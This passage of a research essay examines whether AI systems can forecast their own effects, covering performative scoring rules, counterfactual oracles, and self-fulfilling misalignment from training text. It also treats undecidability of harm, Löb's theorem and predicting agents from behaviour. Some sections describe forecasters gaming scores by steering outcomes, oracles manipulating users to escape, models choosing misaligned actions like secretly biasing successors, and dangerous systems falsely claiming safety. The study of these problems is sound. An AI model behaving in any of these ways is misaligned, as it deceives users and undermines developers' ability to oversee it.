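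Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring scheme can always make honesty the single best policy, whatever decision follows, only if every option has some chance of being chosen. For example, suppose the developers never release the assistant after an answer of 10% or more. Then an answer of 30% always earns the same score, whatever the real risk, and so does an answer of 60%. For honesty to be strictly best, 30% would have to earn more than 60% when the forecaster believes the risk is 30%, and less when the forecaster believes it is 60%, which is impossible because both scores are fixed.

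If every option has some chance of being chosen, the developers can reward honesty simply by dividing the score for each option by the probability of choosing it. If they release the assistant with a probability of 5%, for example, they multiply the penalty by 20. The expected penalty is then the same as if they always released it, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to influence the decision. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for every question if any of them might be marked and the less likely ones count for proportionately more.

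With a single forecaster there are narrow exceptions. Some answers may rule out an option completely, as long as there are other answers arbitrarily close to them that don't. The gradual release rule is an example, because only an answer of exactly 100% rules out a release. Suppose the developers award 1 + p points for a release without serious harm, p − 1 for a release with it, and nothing if they don't release. If the true risk is d, the expected score is

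(1 − p)(1 + p − 2d) = (1 − d)² − (p − d)².

This is highest when p = d, so the honest answer is the best one. But the exception has little practical use, because the developers would still have a 70% chance of releasing an assistant with a 30% risk of serious harm. A different rule could make a dangerous release much less likely, but it couldn't rule out release for every answer above some limit. Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to sometimes take an undesirable action may not be credible, and a promise to release an assistant that had just predicted a disaster would be hard to believe.

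They also propose asking the expert for a recommendation instead and giving the expert a stake in the result. The developers could award the assistant 1 point for a harmless release, deduct 9 points for a release that causes serious harm, and award nothing if they don't release it. If d is the probability of serious harm, recommending release has a positive expected score only when (1 − d) − 9d is above zero, which means d is below 10%. This reproduces the developers' limit without random releases. However, it gives them a yes or no instead of a probability, and works only if the assistant is trying to earn the points and the developers can recognise serious harm when it happens.

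### The answer that scores best

Even when an accurate forecast exists, a forecaster can often get a better score with an inaccurate one. In the bank-run example, Brier's rule gives these expected penalties:

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10.0% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60.0% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90.0% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

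A forecaster that chose its answer only to maximize its score would publish a 100% chance of a bank run. That would overstate the risk, but it would make a run so likely that the forecaster would rarely be wrong. Publishing 100% would also be the worst choice for the bank and its customers.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if reactions vary smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after people react to it. The result leaves aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A proper scoring rule penalizes very small inaccuracies very lightly, so moving the forecast slightly away from a fixed point barely lowers the score for accuracy. The move also changes the event's probability, which can make the event easier to predict. Unless these two effects balance exactly, some inaccurate forecast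 near the fixed point scores better.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a formula for a simple case in which the forecast pulls the true probability towards itself. Suppose an event has a 30% chance before the forecast, and announcing a number moves the chance a fifth of the way towards that number. Under Brier's rule, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is about 23.3%, which makes the actual chance about 28.7%. The expected penalty is only slightly lower than for an accurate forecast of 30% (0.207 rather than 0.210). But the forecast is more than 5 percentage points too low, which is the wrong direction for a warning about harm.

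Chan also considers audits that fine forecasters for misreporting. Larger fines bring the forecaster's best answer closer to the truth, but with a strictly proper scoring rule no finite fine makes it exactly truthful. Paying forecasters a flat fee and relying only on audits would work in theory, but the auditors would need some idea of the true probability, and Chan notes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

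Oesterheld and colleagues' bound for Brier's rule limits these errors. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the error is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the case above, the influence is 0.2 (a one-point change in the forecast moves the true chance by 0.2 points), and 0.2 × 26.7 is 5.3 points, exactly the error. So a forecast with little influence can't be far off. The bound doesn't help with the developers' original 10% limit, where a tiny change in the forecast can move the risk by 30 points. Under that rule, the best-scoring answer to the unconditional question is exactly 10% for any assistant with a risk above about 1%, because that answer stops the release and receives a penalty of only 0.01.

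With two outcomes, other scoring rules can make the error arbitrarily small, but they reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for precision near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. This limit would usually apply to an effect forecast, which would usually distinguish at least between benefit, no effect and harm. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10, but the simulations used randomly generated reactions, so they are weak evidence of how people behave.

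All of this assumes that the forecaster takes its own influence into account when it looks for the best score, which many forecasting systems don't do. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, note that a system trained on examples whose answers were settled independently of its output will answer as if its output had no effect. For instance, a bot trained on questions about past events could not have improved its score by influencing them. It gains an incentive to influence events if developers later train it on ones that its own published forecasts affected. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, the company goes bankrupt as a result, and the system gets a perfect score.

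Developers can also train a forecaster in a way that ignores its influence on the outcome. They adjust the forecast as if the event's probability were fixed, see how people react to the new forecast, and repeat. Treutlein and Hudson developed this idea in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that it leads to fixed points under suitable conditions. Prediction markets in which each trader has little weight also end up close to fixed points, since no trader can move the outcome much.

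With the gradual release rule, a forecast of 0% leads to a risk of 30%. Using each result as the next forecast then gives 21%, 23.7%, 22.9% and so on, settling at about 23.1%. With the 10% limit, the forecast switches between 0% and 30% forever. In the bank-run example, a newspaper that starts at 50% will eventually reach 10%, and one that starts at 70% will reach 90%. The method removes the forecaster's reason to steer towards a particular outcome, but the starting forecast still determines whether the chance of a bank run ends up small or large.

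### Hiding the answer from everyone

A more radical solution is to score the forecaster only when nobody has read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* for an oracle, an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They assumed that the oracle is extremely intelligent and would manipulate its users into setting it free if it could gain from it.

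Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

1. The oracle writes its answer.
2. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores it.
3. Otherwise, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and then read the answer.

The oracle can receive a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so influencing readers can't increase it. Its best policy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

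Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If it became public, each company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on public predictions didn't, because it was still predicting what each company would make if the prediction stayed hidden. When such a prediction was correct, publishing it made the actual profit 30% higher than predicted. For example, a company that would otherwise make 6 made 7.8 after the network publicly predicted 6. An accurate public prediction would have been 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

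The network was too simple to manipulate anyone, so the experiment demonstrates the design but doesn't test whether it prevents manipulation. The result does match the theory. For some questions, people need a hidden-world forecast. For example, a government might want to know how bad a flu season will be if it issues no warning.

The developers' question is harder to fit into this scheme. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people try the treatment when an erasure occurs. Likewise, if the developers hold the assistant back after every erasure, the correct hidden-world forecast is that it will cause no harm, and they learn nothing about the risk of release. To learn about that risk, they have to release the assistant after an erasure without consulting its forecast. If they erase one answer in a hundred, one assistant in a hundred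 goes out to ten million people regardless of its forecast.

Hiding the forecast also doesn't stop the assistant from affecting the outcome through its later actions. An oracle influences the world only through its answer, but the assistant would spend the following year talking to users, and its score would depend on what happened to them. If it had predicted that 5% of users would stop taking a medicine, it could make the prediction come true through its advice. The developers could prevent this by having a separate system make the forecast, but then the assistant would no longer be forecasting its own effects.

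Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers, such as yes and no, which makes it hard for the oracle to manipulate anyone through clever wording. But they warn against using it for questions whose answers can make an unlikely outcome likely, and a yes or no that decides the release can have this effect.

### When descriptions of AI become training text

Forecasts and other descriptions of AI can also affect outcomes by entering the training data of later models. That data includes a great deal of internet text about AI deceiving or overpowering people. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the worry that models learn from this text to predict that AI will behave this way, and then behave this way themselves. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model acts on aims that conflict with what its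 developers intended.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). They trained one on ordinary text and another on text with most of the material about AI removed. For the other two, they added artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training text. One model received documents in which the AI behaved badly, and the other received documents in which it behaved well. They then gave all four models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and measured how often each model chose the misaligned one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to its own values. The added documents covered only some of these scenarios.

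| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The results support the hopeful version of the hypothesis much better than the worrying one. Documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while documents about badly behaved AI raised misaligned choices by only 6 points in the scenarios they covered and not at all in others. Each covered scenario had thousands of documents written about it, so the 6-point rise may reflect little more than the model learning the answers. The stronger evidence that ordinary text does harm is that misaligned choices fell when text about AI was removed. But the filter flagged more than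 9% of the original pretraining text, so the two models differed in other ways too.

The effects also changed after post-training turned the models into assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one too. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. According to a summary of *Alignment Pretraining* on the Alignment Forum, harmless further fine-tuning partly undid the post-training, moving models back towards their earlier rates of misaligned choices.

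The scenarios measure what a model says an AI assistant would do. Earlier results on self-prediction showed that this can differ greatly from what the model does as an agent. The models were also far smaller than current ones, and the researchers trained each version only once. A later study, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), tested adding such documents late in a model's initial training and found the benefits less dependable. The documents helped under favourable conditions, but the effect carried over inconsistently to behaviour that the researchers couldn't demonstrate directly, and later training on small amounts of conflicting data could override it. That study was also limited because it covered few model families and mostly trained one model per condition.

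A model's self-reports can pass on bad behaviour. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on statements that another version had made about itself. That version had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences. The original became misaligned too, at a slightly higher rate than the version that had produced the statements. Statements from the original model had no similar effect. The increase appeared when the model acted as an agent, while misalignment in what it said stayed relatively low, so developers who only talked to it might have missed most of the change.

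This doesn't prove that the model came to fit the description it read. Models can pick up traits from another model's output even when the text seems unrelated to those traits. The researchers say this effect, called subliminal learning, might explain their result. Separating the two explanations would require training models on equally alarming self-descriptions written by a model that behaves well.

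A single forecast about the advice assistant on the company's website would probably make no measurable difference to later models, since Tice and colleagues added millions of documents to get their results. Fine-tuning the next version on thousands of this version's self-reports would be riskier, because it could pass on bad behaviour and change the conduct that the reports describe. In a LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the researchers didn't expect to recommend removing all discussion of AI from the training text, because models would then understand AI much less well. An assistant that had read almost nothing about AI systems might behave slightly better, but it would have very little knowledge to draw on when its developers asked what its effects would be.

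## Does logic forbid a program from knowing whether it will do harm?

People's reactions to a forecast can make accuracy impossible, as when developers cancel a release because it was forecast to be dangerous. Some researchers argue that mathematics also rules out any fully reliable test for harmful programs, even if nobody hears the result. Their argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 theorem about programs that never stop.

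### The halting problem

A program that counts from 1 to 10 stops, and one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a negative number runs forever. Other cases are much harder to judge. A program that searches the whole numbers for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture will stop only if the conjecture is false, so anyone who knew whether it stops would know whether the conjecture is true.

The halting problem asks for a single procedure that takes any program and any input and always works out, in a finite time, whether the program will stop. Turing proved that there is no such procedure:

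1. Suppose somebody has written one, called Halt. Given a program T and an input I, it returns "yes" if T stops on I and "no" if T runs forever.
2. Write a new program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses Halt to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If Halt returns "yes", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Halt returns "no", Contrary stops.
3. Run Contrary on its own text. If Halt returns "yes", Contrary runs forever. If Halt returns "no", it stops.
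4. Halt is wrong either way, so it can't be the procedure that step 1 supposed.

Running a program and waiting doesn't always show whether it will stop. If it stops, we have the answer, but if it is still running after a year, it might stop the next day or never. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no procedure can answer every case of it correctly.

### From halting to harm

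*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) extends this result to harm. It considers a procedure, Harm(R, D), that returns TRUE if running program R on input D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. The paper assumes a precise definition of harm.

Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I and has two lines:

- Run T on I.
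- Run HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

The first line is harmless, because T runs in isolation from the outside world. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Harm works for every program and every input.
2. Apply it to HaltHarm, with T and I as the input.
3. If T stops on I, HaltHarm reaches its second line and harms people, so Harm returns TRUE.
4. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches its second line, so Harm returns FALSE.
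5. Harm therefore reveals whether T stops on I, for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so Harm can't exist.

The proof is valid, but it has little to do with harm. If we replace HarmHumans with a routine that prints the word "sorry", the same steps prove that no procedure can tell which programs will print that word.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, makes this general. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI models. It assumes a perfect "judge", a function that takes a model's input and output and returns True if the output is acceptable. Even with this judge, no verifier could tell,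 for every possible model, whether all its outputs would be acceptable. To show that any proposed verifier fails, the paper describes a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. The model then produces an unacceptable output if the verifier approves it, and only acceptable outputs if the verifier rejects it.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objected that Rice's theorem doesn't cover every property that matters for safety, because some depend on how a program works as well as on its outputs. In his example, a driverless bus carrying schoolchildren has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. A program that reaches the best answer an hour later has the same outputs as a fast one, but nobody would call it safe. Fox also proved that some properties of this kind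 are undecidable anyway, so he leaves the question open. His objection doesn't refute the HaltHarm proof, which relies directly on Turing's result. But that proof requires harm to count however late it comes, which matters a great deal for the advice assistant.

### Why the proof doesn't settle the developers' question

The developers want to know about serious harm within a year. A computer can carry out only a finite number of steps in a year, so a checker could simulate those steps and then stop. This would work even for HaltHarm, because if T hadn't stopped by then, any harm would come too late to count. Nobody could run such a simulation in practice, as it would also have to include ten million users, but that is because we lack the computing power and knowledge, not because of the halting problem.

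The proof also rules out only a method that works for every program, and the developers need to assess just one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, which anyone can predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

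Alfonseca and colleagues' own example of the difficulty supports this reply. A "busy beaver" is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as a program of its size can before stopping. The record holder with five internal states stops after 47,176,870 steps, and in 2016 there were still about 40 five-state programs that nobody could prove would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, without needing a general method for all programs, which can't exist. However, the difficulty rises very steeply with the number of states. The six-state record in 2016 was more than 10^36,534 steps.

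The theorem rules out only a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every program, so it also allows one that sometimes returns "unknown". A checker that returns "safe" when it finds a proof, and "unknown" otherwise, never has to be wrong. It will fail to approve some safe programs, but developers may accept that. Engineers already verify some safety-critical software this way, including software for scheduling trains, though only for restricted kinds of program.

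Undecidability also doesn't weaken statistical evidence. Three million independent conversations without harm still support the claim that the rate of harm is below one in a million. In the journal version of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) accept that approximate checking is possible, with an error rate that can be as small as we like but not zero.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue from their theorem that nobody can contain a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best human minds), but the argument assumes that such a system could run any program. CSER replies that engineers could build it not to run arbitrary programs. This may be hard, since a language model with external memory can in principle carry out any computation. A person with a pencil and enough paper can too, but people don't normally run arbitrary programs. The theorem matters more in practice for an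 assistant that runs code for its users, because a user could send it a program like HaltHarm. Even then, limiting how long the code runs and blocking its access to the outside world would solve most of the problem.

### Building only systems that stop

In response to the theorem, Melo and colleagues propose building only AI systems that provably stop, rather than building a system and then trying to find out whether it is safe. This would make questions about the systems' behaviour decidable.

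A neural network with a fixed number of layers already meets this condition, because it does a fixed amount of calculation for each input. If the input is L bits long, a checker could try all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each output. But there are about 2 × 10^90 possible inputs of 300 bits, or about 38 characters of ordinary text, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

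Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that applies the judge to each output before release and replaces any output that fails with a harmless standard one. This guarantees that every released output passes, so nobody needs to predict what the network will produce.

The guarantee weakens when developers run the network in a loop to make an agent. Each step may pass the judge even though the steps together do something that can't be seen in any one of them, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

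This would give developers a system that they could analyse, but not necessarily a safe one, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. An agent can do serious harm in five minutes and still stop on schedule. The judge is a bigger problem, because for the advice assistant it would have to predict from the text of a reply whether the reader will end up better or worse off. That is the effect forecast the developers wanted, so the filter depends on the hardest part already being solved. It would work much better for narrow rules that a program can check, such as a maximum dose for each drug.

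Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a guarantee for one finite system does not cover what the system will become if it can rewrite itself. He proves that no algorithm can tell for every safe system whether it will still be safe after its next modification. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can remain certified as safe. This seems too strong, because the proof again rules out only a method that works for all systems and all ways of changing them. Suppose a system can rewrite everything except a fixed output filter that it cannot bypass. Its behaviour may keep changing, but it will never release an output that the filter rejects.

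### A program that defies its own forecast

Turing's proof also suggests a more direct argument against self-prediction. Imagine a program that must choose between A and B and contains a predictor of its own choice. It works like this:

1. It obtains a copy of its own code, which computer scientists have shown that any program can do.
2. It runs the predictor on that code.
3. If the prediction is A, it chooses B. If the prediction is B, it chooses A.

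The predictor must either be wrong or fail to give an answer. But a second predictor that the program doesn't contain can still predict the choice correctly. It can run the first predictor and, if the output is A, predict B.

Philosophers argued about such contrary agents long before language models existed. According to Takács, Karl Popper derived the impossibility of self-prediction in 1950 from the work of Kurt Gödel, who had proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements that can be neither proved nor refuted within it.

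Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined a person who cares more about being unpredicted than about which option he gets. The person knows everything the predictor knows and can do the same calculations. If the predictor's information implies that he will choose A, he can work this out too and choose B. So the information either contains a mistake or implies no prediction. This holds even if the predictor keeps the prediction secret, because the person can work it out himself. Scriven noted that it would be simple to program a computer to do the same.

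The predictor can't solve this by expecting it and reversing the prediction, as people often suggest. The person can reconstruct the reversal too, and then do something other than whatever the predictor finally predicts.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson (1966) point out an unstated premise in Scriven's argument, that the predictor and the person trying to avoid prediction can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what this person, whom they call the avoider, will calculate, while the avoider has to repeat the predictor's calculation. Suppose, as a simple illustration, that each needs at least one more step than the other. A predictor with 1,001 steps can predict an avoider with 1,000, but an avoider with 1,002 can escape that predictor. No pair of numbers lets both finish, because each number would have to be larger than the other.

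For every avoider there could be a predictor who predicts him correctly, and every predictor could in turn be evaded by some avoider. This doesn't prove Scriven's claim that some avoider could escape every predictor. Letting the avoider calculate for as long as he needs doesn't help, because if the predictor may do the same, each waits for the other and neither finishes. Lewis and Richardson's reply seems right, and it is good news for developers who make predictions from outside with more computing power than the system has.

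It doesn't help with self-forecasts in the same way. When the developers ask the assistant what it will do, the forecast comes first, and the assistant may still have it in memory when it acts, in which case a contrary assistant wouldn't need to reconstruct the forecast.

But there is little reason to expect an advice assistant to do the opposite of what is forecast. The poor self-predictions that researchers have measured seem to come from a lack of information, and there is no sign that the models changed their behaviour to prove the forecasts wrong. The most common cause would be a user who pastes the forecast into a conversation and tells the assistant to do the opposite. That could falsify a forecast about one reply, but a few such users would barely affect a forecast about a billion replies. The problem is more serious for systems that gain from surprising an opponent, as a poker program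 does and as an AI system trying to avoid detection would.

Even a contrary system can defy a forecast only by choosing among the options open to it. Scriven granted that we can always predict that a person will choose one of the available alternatives. If a chess program's software allows only legal moves, the program can falsify any forecast of which move it will make, but not the forecast that the move will be legal. An unpredictable system can therefore be safe if all its options are safe, but an assistant that answers in ordinary language has some dangerous ones.

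### Can a system prove that it is safe?

A different logical limit applies to a system that wants a proof of its own safety. Let T be a formal system that can do ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "T can prove P". We would like T to be able to prove □P → P for every statement P, which would mean that anything T can prove is true. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that T can do this only for statements it can prove anyway:

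If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The proof uses Gödel's method of constructing statements that refer to themselves:

1. Construct a statement L that is equivalent, provably in T, to "if T can prove L, then P". In symbols, T proves L ↔ (□L → P).
2. If T can prove L, it can also prove □L → P, by step 1. It can prove □L as well, because it can check its own proofs. Together these give a proof of P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □P.
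3. We assumed that T proves □P → P. Combining this with step 2, T proves □L → P.
4. By step 1, this is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T can therefore prove □L, and step 3 then gives P.

Suppose T could prove, for every statement, that if T proves the statement, then the statement is true. T would then prove every statement, including 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't prove that all its own proofs are reliable.

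Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) why this matters for an AI that acts only on proof. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving it safe, and is deciding whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't foresee which actions the successor will take, but it knows that the successor will have proved each one safe. To approve the successor, it must infer from "the successor has proved that this action is safe" that the action really is safe. This inference has the form □P → P, where P is a statement the agent hasn't proved. If both use the same formal system, Löb's theorem blocks the inference. The agent faces the same problem when it considers whether to trust its own future decisions.

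The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor can then approve only a still weaker one. An agent that starts with 100 levels of trust can give its successor 99, that successor can give the next one 98, and so on until none are left. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this, including one that replaces the number of levels with a variable, so that an agent can approve successors of the same design. They thought these methods only partly solved the underlying problem.

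Later work mostly stopped requiring certainty. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Roughly, it learns to treat its own later probabilities as reliable. It can also handle a probabilistic version of the contrary program, a series of statements that are each true only if the algorithm gives them a probability below 50%. Its probabilities for these statements approach 50%, much like the fixed points of announced forecasts. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes.

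Löb's theorem doesn't stop a program from proving particular facts about itself, such as that its software will never send more than ten emails a day. Developers can also reason about the program in a stronger formal system than the one it uses. Today's language models don't need a proof before acting, so the theorem doesn't explain why the advice assistant is hard to trust. It would matter much more for a future system that had to guarantee the safety of every system it might build.

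### Is prediction more basic than alignment?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum tried to reach a broader conclusion without relying on computability. In an essay for a competition run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, they argue that predicting an AI's outcomes is a more basic problem than alignment, the task of giving AI systems values that match our own. They say we can't know that a system is aligned unless we know what it will tend to bring about.

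One objection is that we can know a system's goal without predicting its actions. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but we know that the move will help it win. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this depends on what a goal is. If a goal is a summary of how the system tends to behave, we have to predict its behaviour to know the goal. If it is something the system learned in training, we may be wrong about what it learned. A robot trained to find a red square in a maze might have learned to seek out anything red, and start painting the floor red when it gets hold of some paint. Building the goal in directly would solve the problem, but developers don't know how to do this for the most capable systems.

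This is a good argument against taking a system's goals for granted. But Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat prediction as including any method of showing that outcomes will be acceptable, so it is almost true by definition that prediction comes first.

They also suspect a paradox: the more intelligent a system is, the harder it should be to predict by simple means. Their argument for this has two premises:

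1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before deliberating.
2. If there were a reliable safety predictor for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could run it, and so predict with certainty the results of deliberations that affect safety.

If the premises were true, no such predictor could exist. The second premise assumes that the predictor is simpler than the system and that a sufficiently intelligent system can use any mechanism simpler than itself.

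The argument works only against forecasts made with certainty. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that people can often predict their own decisions with high probability, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. They reply that with stakes this high, a probabilistic forecast needs a provable margin of error, and nobody knows how to provide one for a generally intelligent system. When Kuhn restated the case in *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a reader objected that we have never known anything for certain in advance. Kuhn answered that people should still become more pessimistic about alignment once they see that it depends on prediction. That is reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim than that the forecast is impossible.

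The premises also seem to use "result" in two senses. A chess player can't know which move she will choose before thinking about it, but she can be certain that it will be legal. Similarly, a system might not know what it will decide, but still know that its deliberation won't lead to a certain kind of harm because its software blocks the necessary actions. The first premise is plausible for the decision itself, but predicting safety requires knowing only the range of possible decisions.

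Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider two other ways around the problem. The first is to build a system that can't run its own predictor, for instance because it can't read its own code. They call this ad hoc and say they have no idea how to do it. But a deployed chatbot normally receives text and can't access the file of numbers that defines it, so ordinary security already partly achieves this. The second is to use a predictor that is more complex than the system but not itself intelligent. They think such a predictor is purely hypothetical, and nobody has built one that could guarantee safety.

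They also cite a 1970 theorem of Conant and Ashby to argue that anything that controls a system well must have the same structure as the system, and so might be just as dangerous. The theorem is weaker than that, because it allows a controller's model to treat many states of the system as one. A thermostat, for example, controls the temperature of a house with a model that contains little more than "too cold" and "warm enough".

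### Outside observers face limits too

If self-prediction is unreliable, developers might prefer to observe what the system does and infer from that how it will behave in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated the limits of this approach. They assumed an ideal case, in which the AI always chooses what it believes is best and has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the setting where people have observed it.

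In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the observers know how patients do on each. Suppose 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Of these, half do well on treatment 0 and all do well on treatment 1. Of the other 60%, a third do well whichever treatment they get. The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Which treatment will it choose?

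Treatment 1 worked for everyone with healthy blood pressure, which is a reason to choose it, but those patients may have done well because they were also fitter or more careful about their health. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond when a drug corrects their blood pressure, so the AI could expect any share of them, from none to all, to do well.

| | Do well, already had healthy blood pressure | Do well, blood pressure corrected by the drug | Total the AI might expect |
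|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 20% of all patients | 0% to 60% | 20% to 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 40% of all patients | 0% to 60% | 40% to 100% |

The ranges overlap, so the AI might prefer either treatment, and we can't tell which from its past behaviour. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from a situation that nobody has observed. The uncertainty would shrink if the new situation were closer to the old one. If 90% of patients had started with healthy blood pressure and responded in the same proportions, the ranges would be 45% to 55% for treatment 0 and 90% to 100% for treatment 1. Observers could then be sure that the AI wouldn't choose treatment 0.

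Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the AI in several settings can narrow the ranges. But if the AI learns only that something relevant has changed, and observers don't know how it changed, they can't use the AI's past behaviour to rule out any decision. The ranges are wider if the AI might make small mistakes or pursue a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended.

Observers also learn little about what the AI believes about harm. Treatment 1 looks better overall, because 60% of patients do well on it and only 40% do well on treatment 0. But among patients without healthy blood pressure, the third who do well on treatment 0 could be the same people as the third who do well on treatment 1, or entirely different people. The same results therefore fit a belief that treatment 1 harms nobody or a belief that it harms as many as 20% of all patients, who would have done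 well on treatment 0. Beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer. Whatever the AI does, observers can never conclude that it believes its decisions are close to fair, meaning that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group.

These limits apply to people who only watch the AI. Developers can also test it on patients who take the second drug, or study its internal workings. They could also ask it which treatment it would choose and why, and the answer might settle the matter if they had reason to believe it.

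## Would a dangerous system describe itself differently from a safe one?

Suppose the developers ask their advice assistant whether it is dangerous, and it says it is safe. However detailed or sincere that answer sounds, it is evidence of safety only if a dangerous assistant would be less likely to give it than a safe one.

### What the answer is worth

The developers might learn little from asking, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Before asking, they think there is a 10% chance that the assistant is dangerous. Suppose that 99% of safe systems and 95% of dangerous ones say "I am safe", and that the rest say they are dangerous. Then 1,000 systems like this one would answer as follows.

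| | Say "I am safe" | Admit to being dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe systems | 891 | 9 | 900 |
| All systems | 986 | 14 | 1,000 |

Of the 986 systems that say they are safe, 95 are dangerous, so a system's claim to be safe lowers the chance that it is dangerous only from 10% to about 9.6%. Of the 14 that say they are dangerous, 5 are, so that claim raises the chance to about 36%.

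Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, explains the difference. We multiply the odds that a system is dangerous by the rate at which dangerous systems give an answer, divided by the rate at which safe ones give it. The odds start at 1 to 9. Dangerous systems admit to danger five times as often as safe ones (5% against 1%), so an admission raises the odds to 5 to 9. But nearly every system says "I am safe", and dangerous ones say it 0.96 times as often as safe ones, so hearing it barely changes the odds.

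The reassurance would be worth more if fewer dangerous systems gave it. The next table keeps the rate for safe systems at 99%.

| Dangerous systems that say "I am safe" | Chance of danger after "I am safe" | Chance of danger after an admission |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 95% | 9.6% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 91% |

Admissions are not evidence of danger if safe systems make them just as often as dangerous ones. If 5% of safe systems also admitted to being dangerous, an admission would leave the chance that a system is dangerous at 10%. A chatbot told to be harsh, as Grok was by its user, may well admit to being dangerous whether or not it is.

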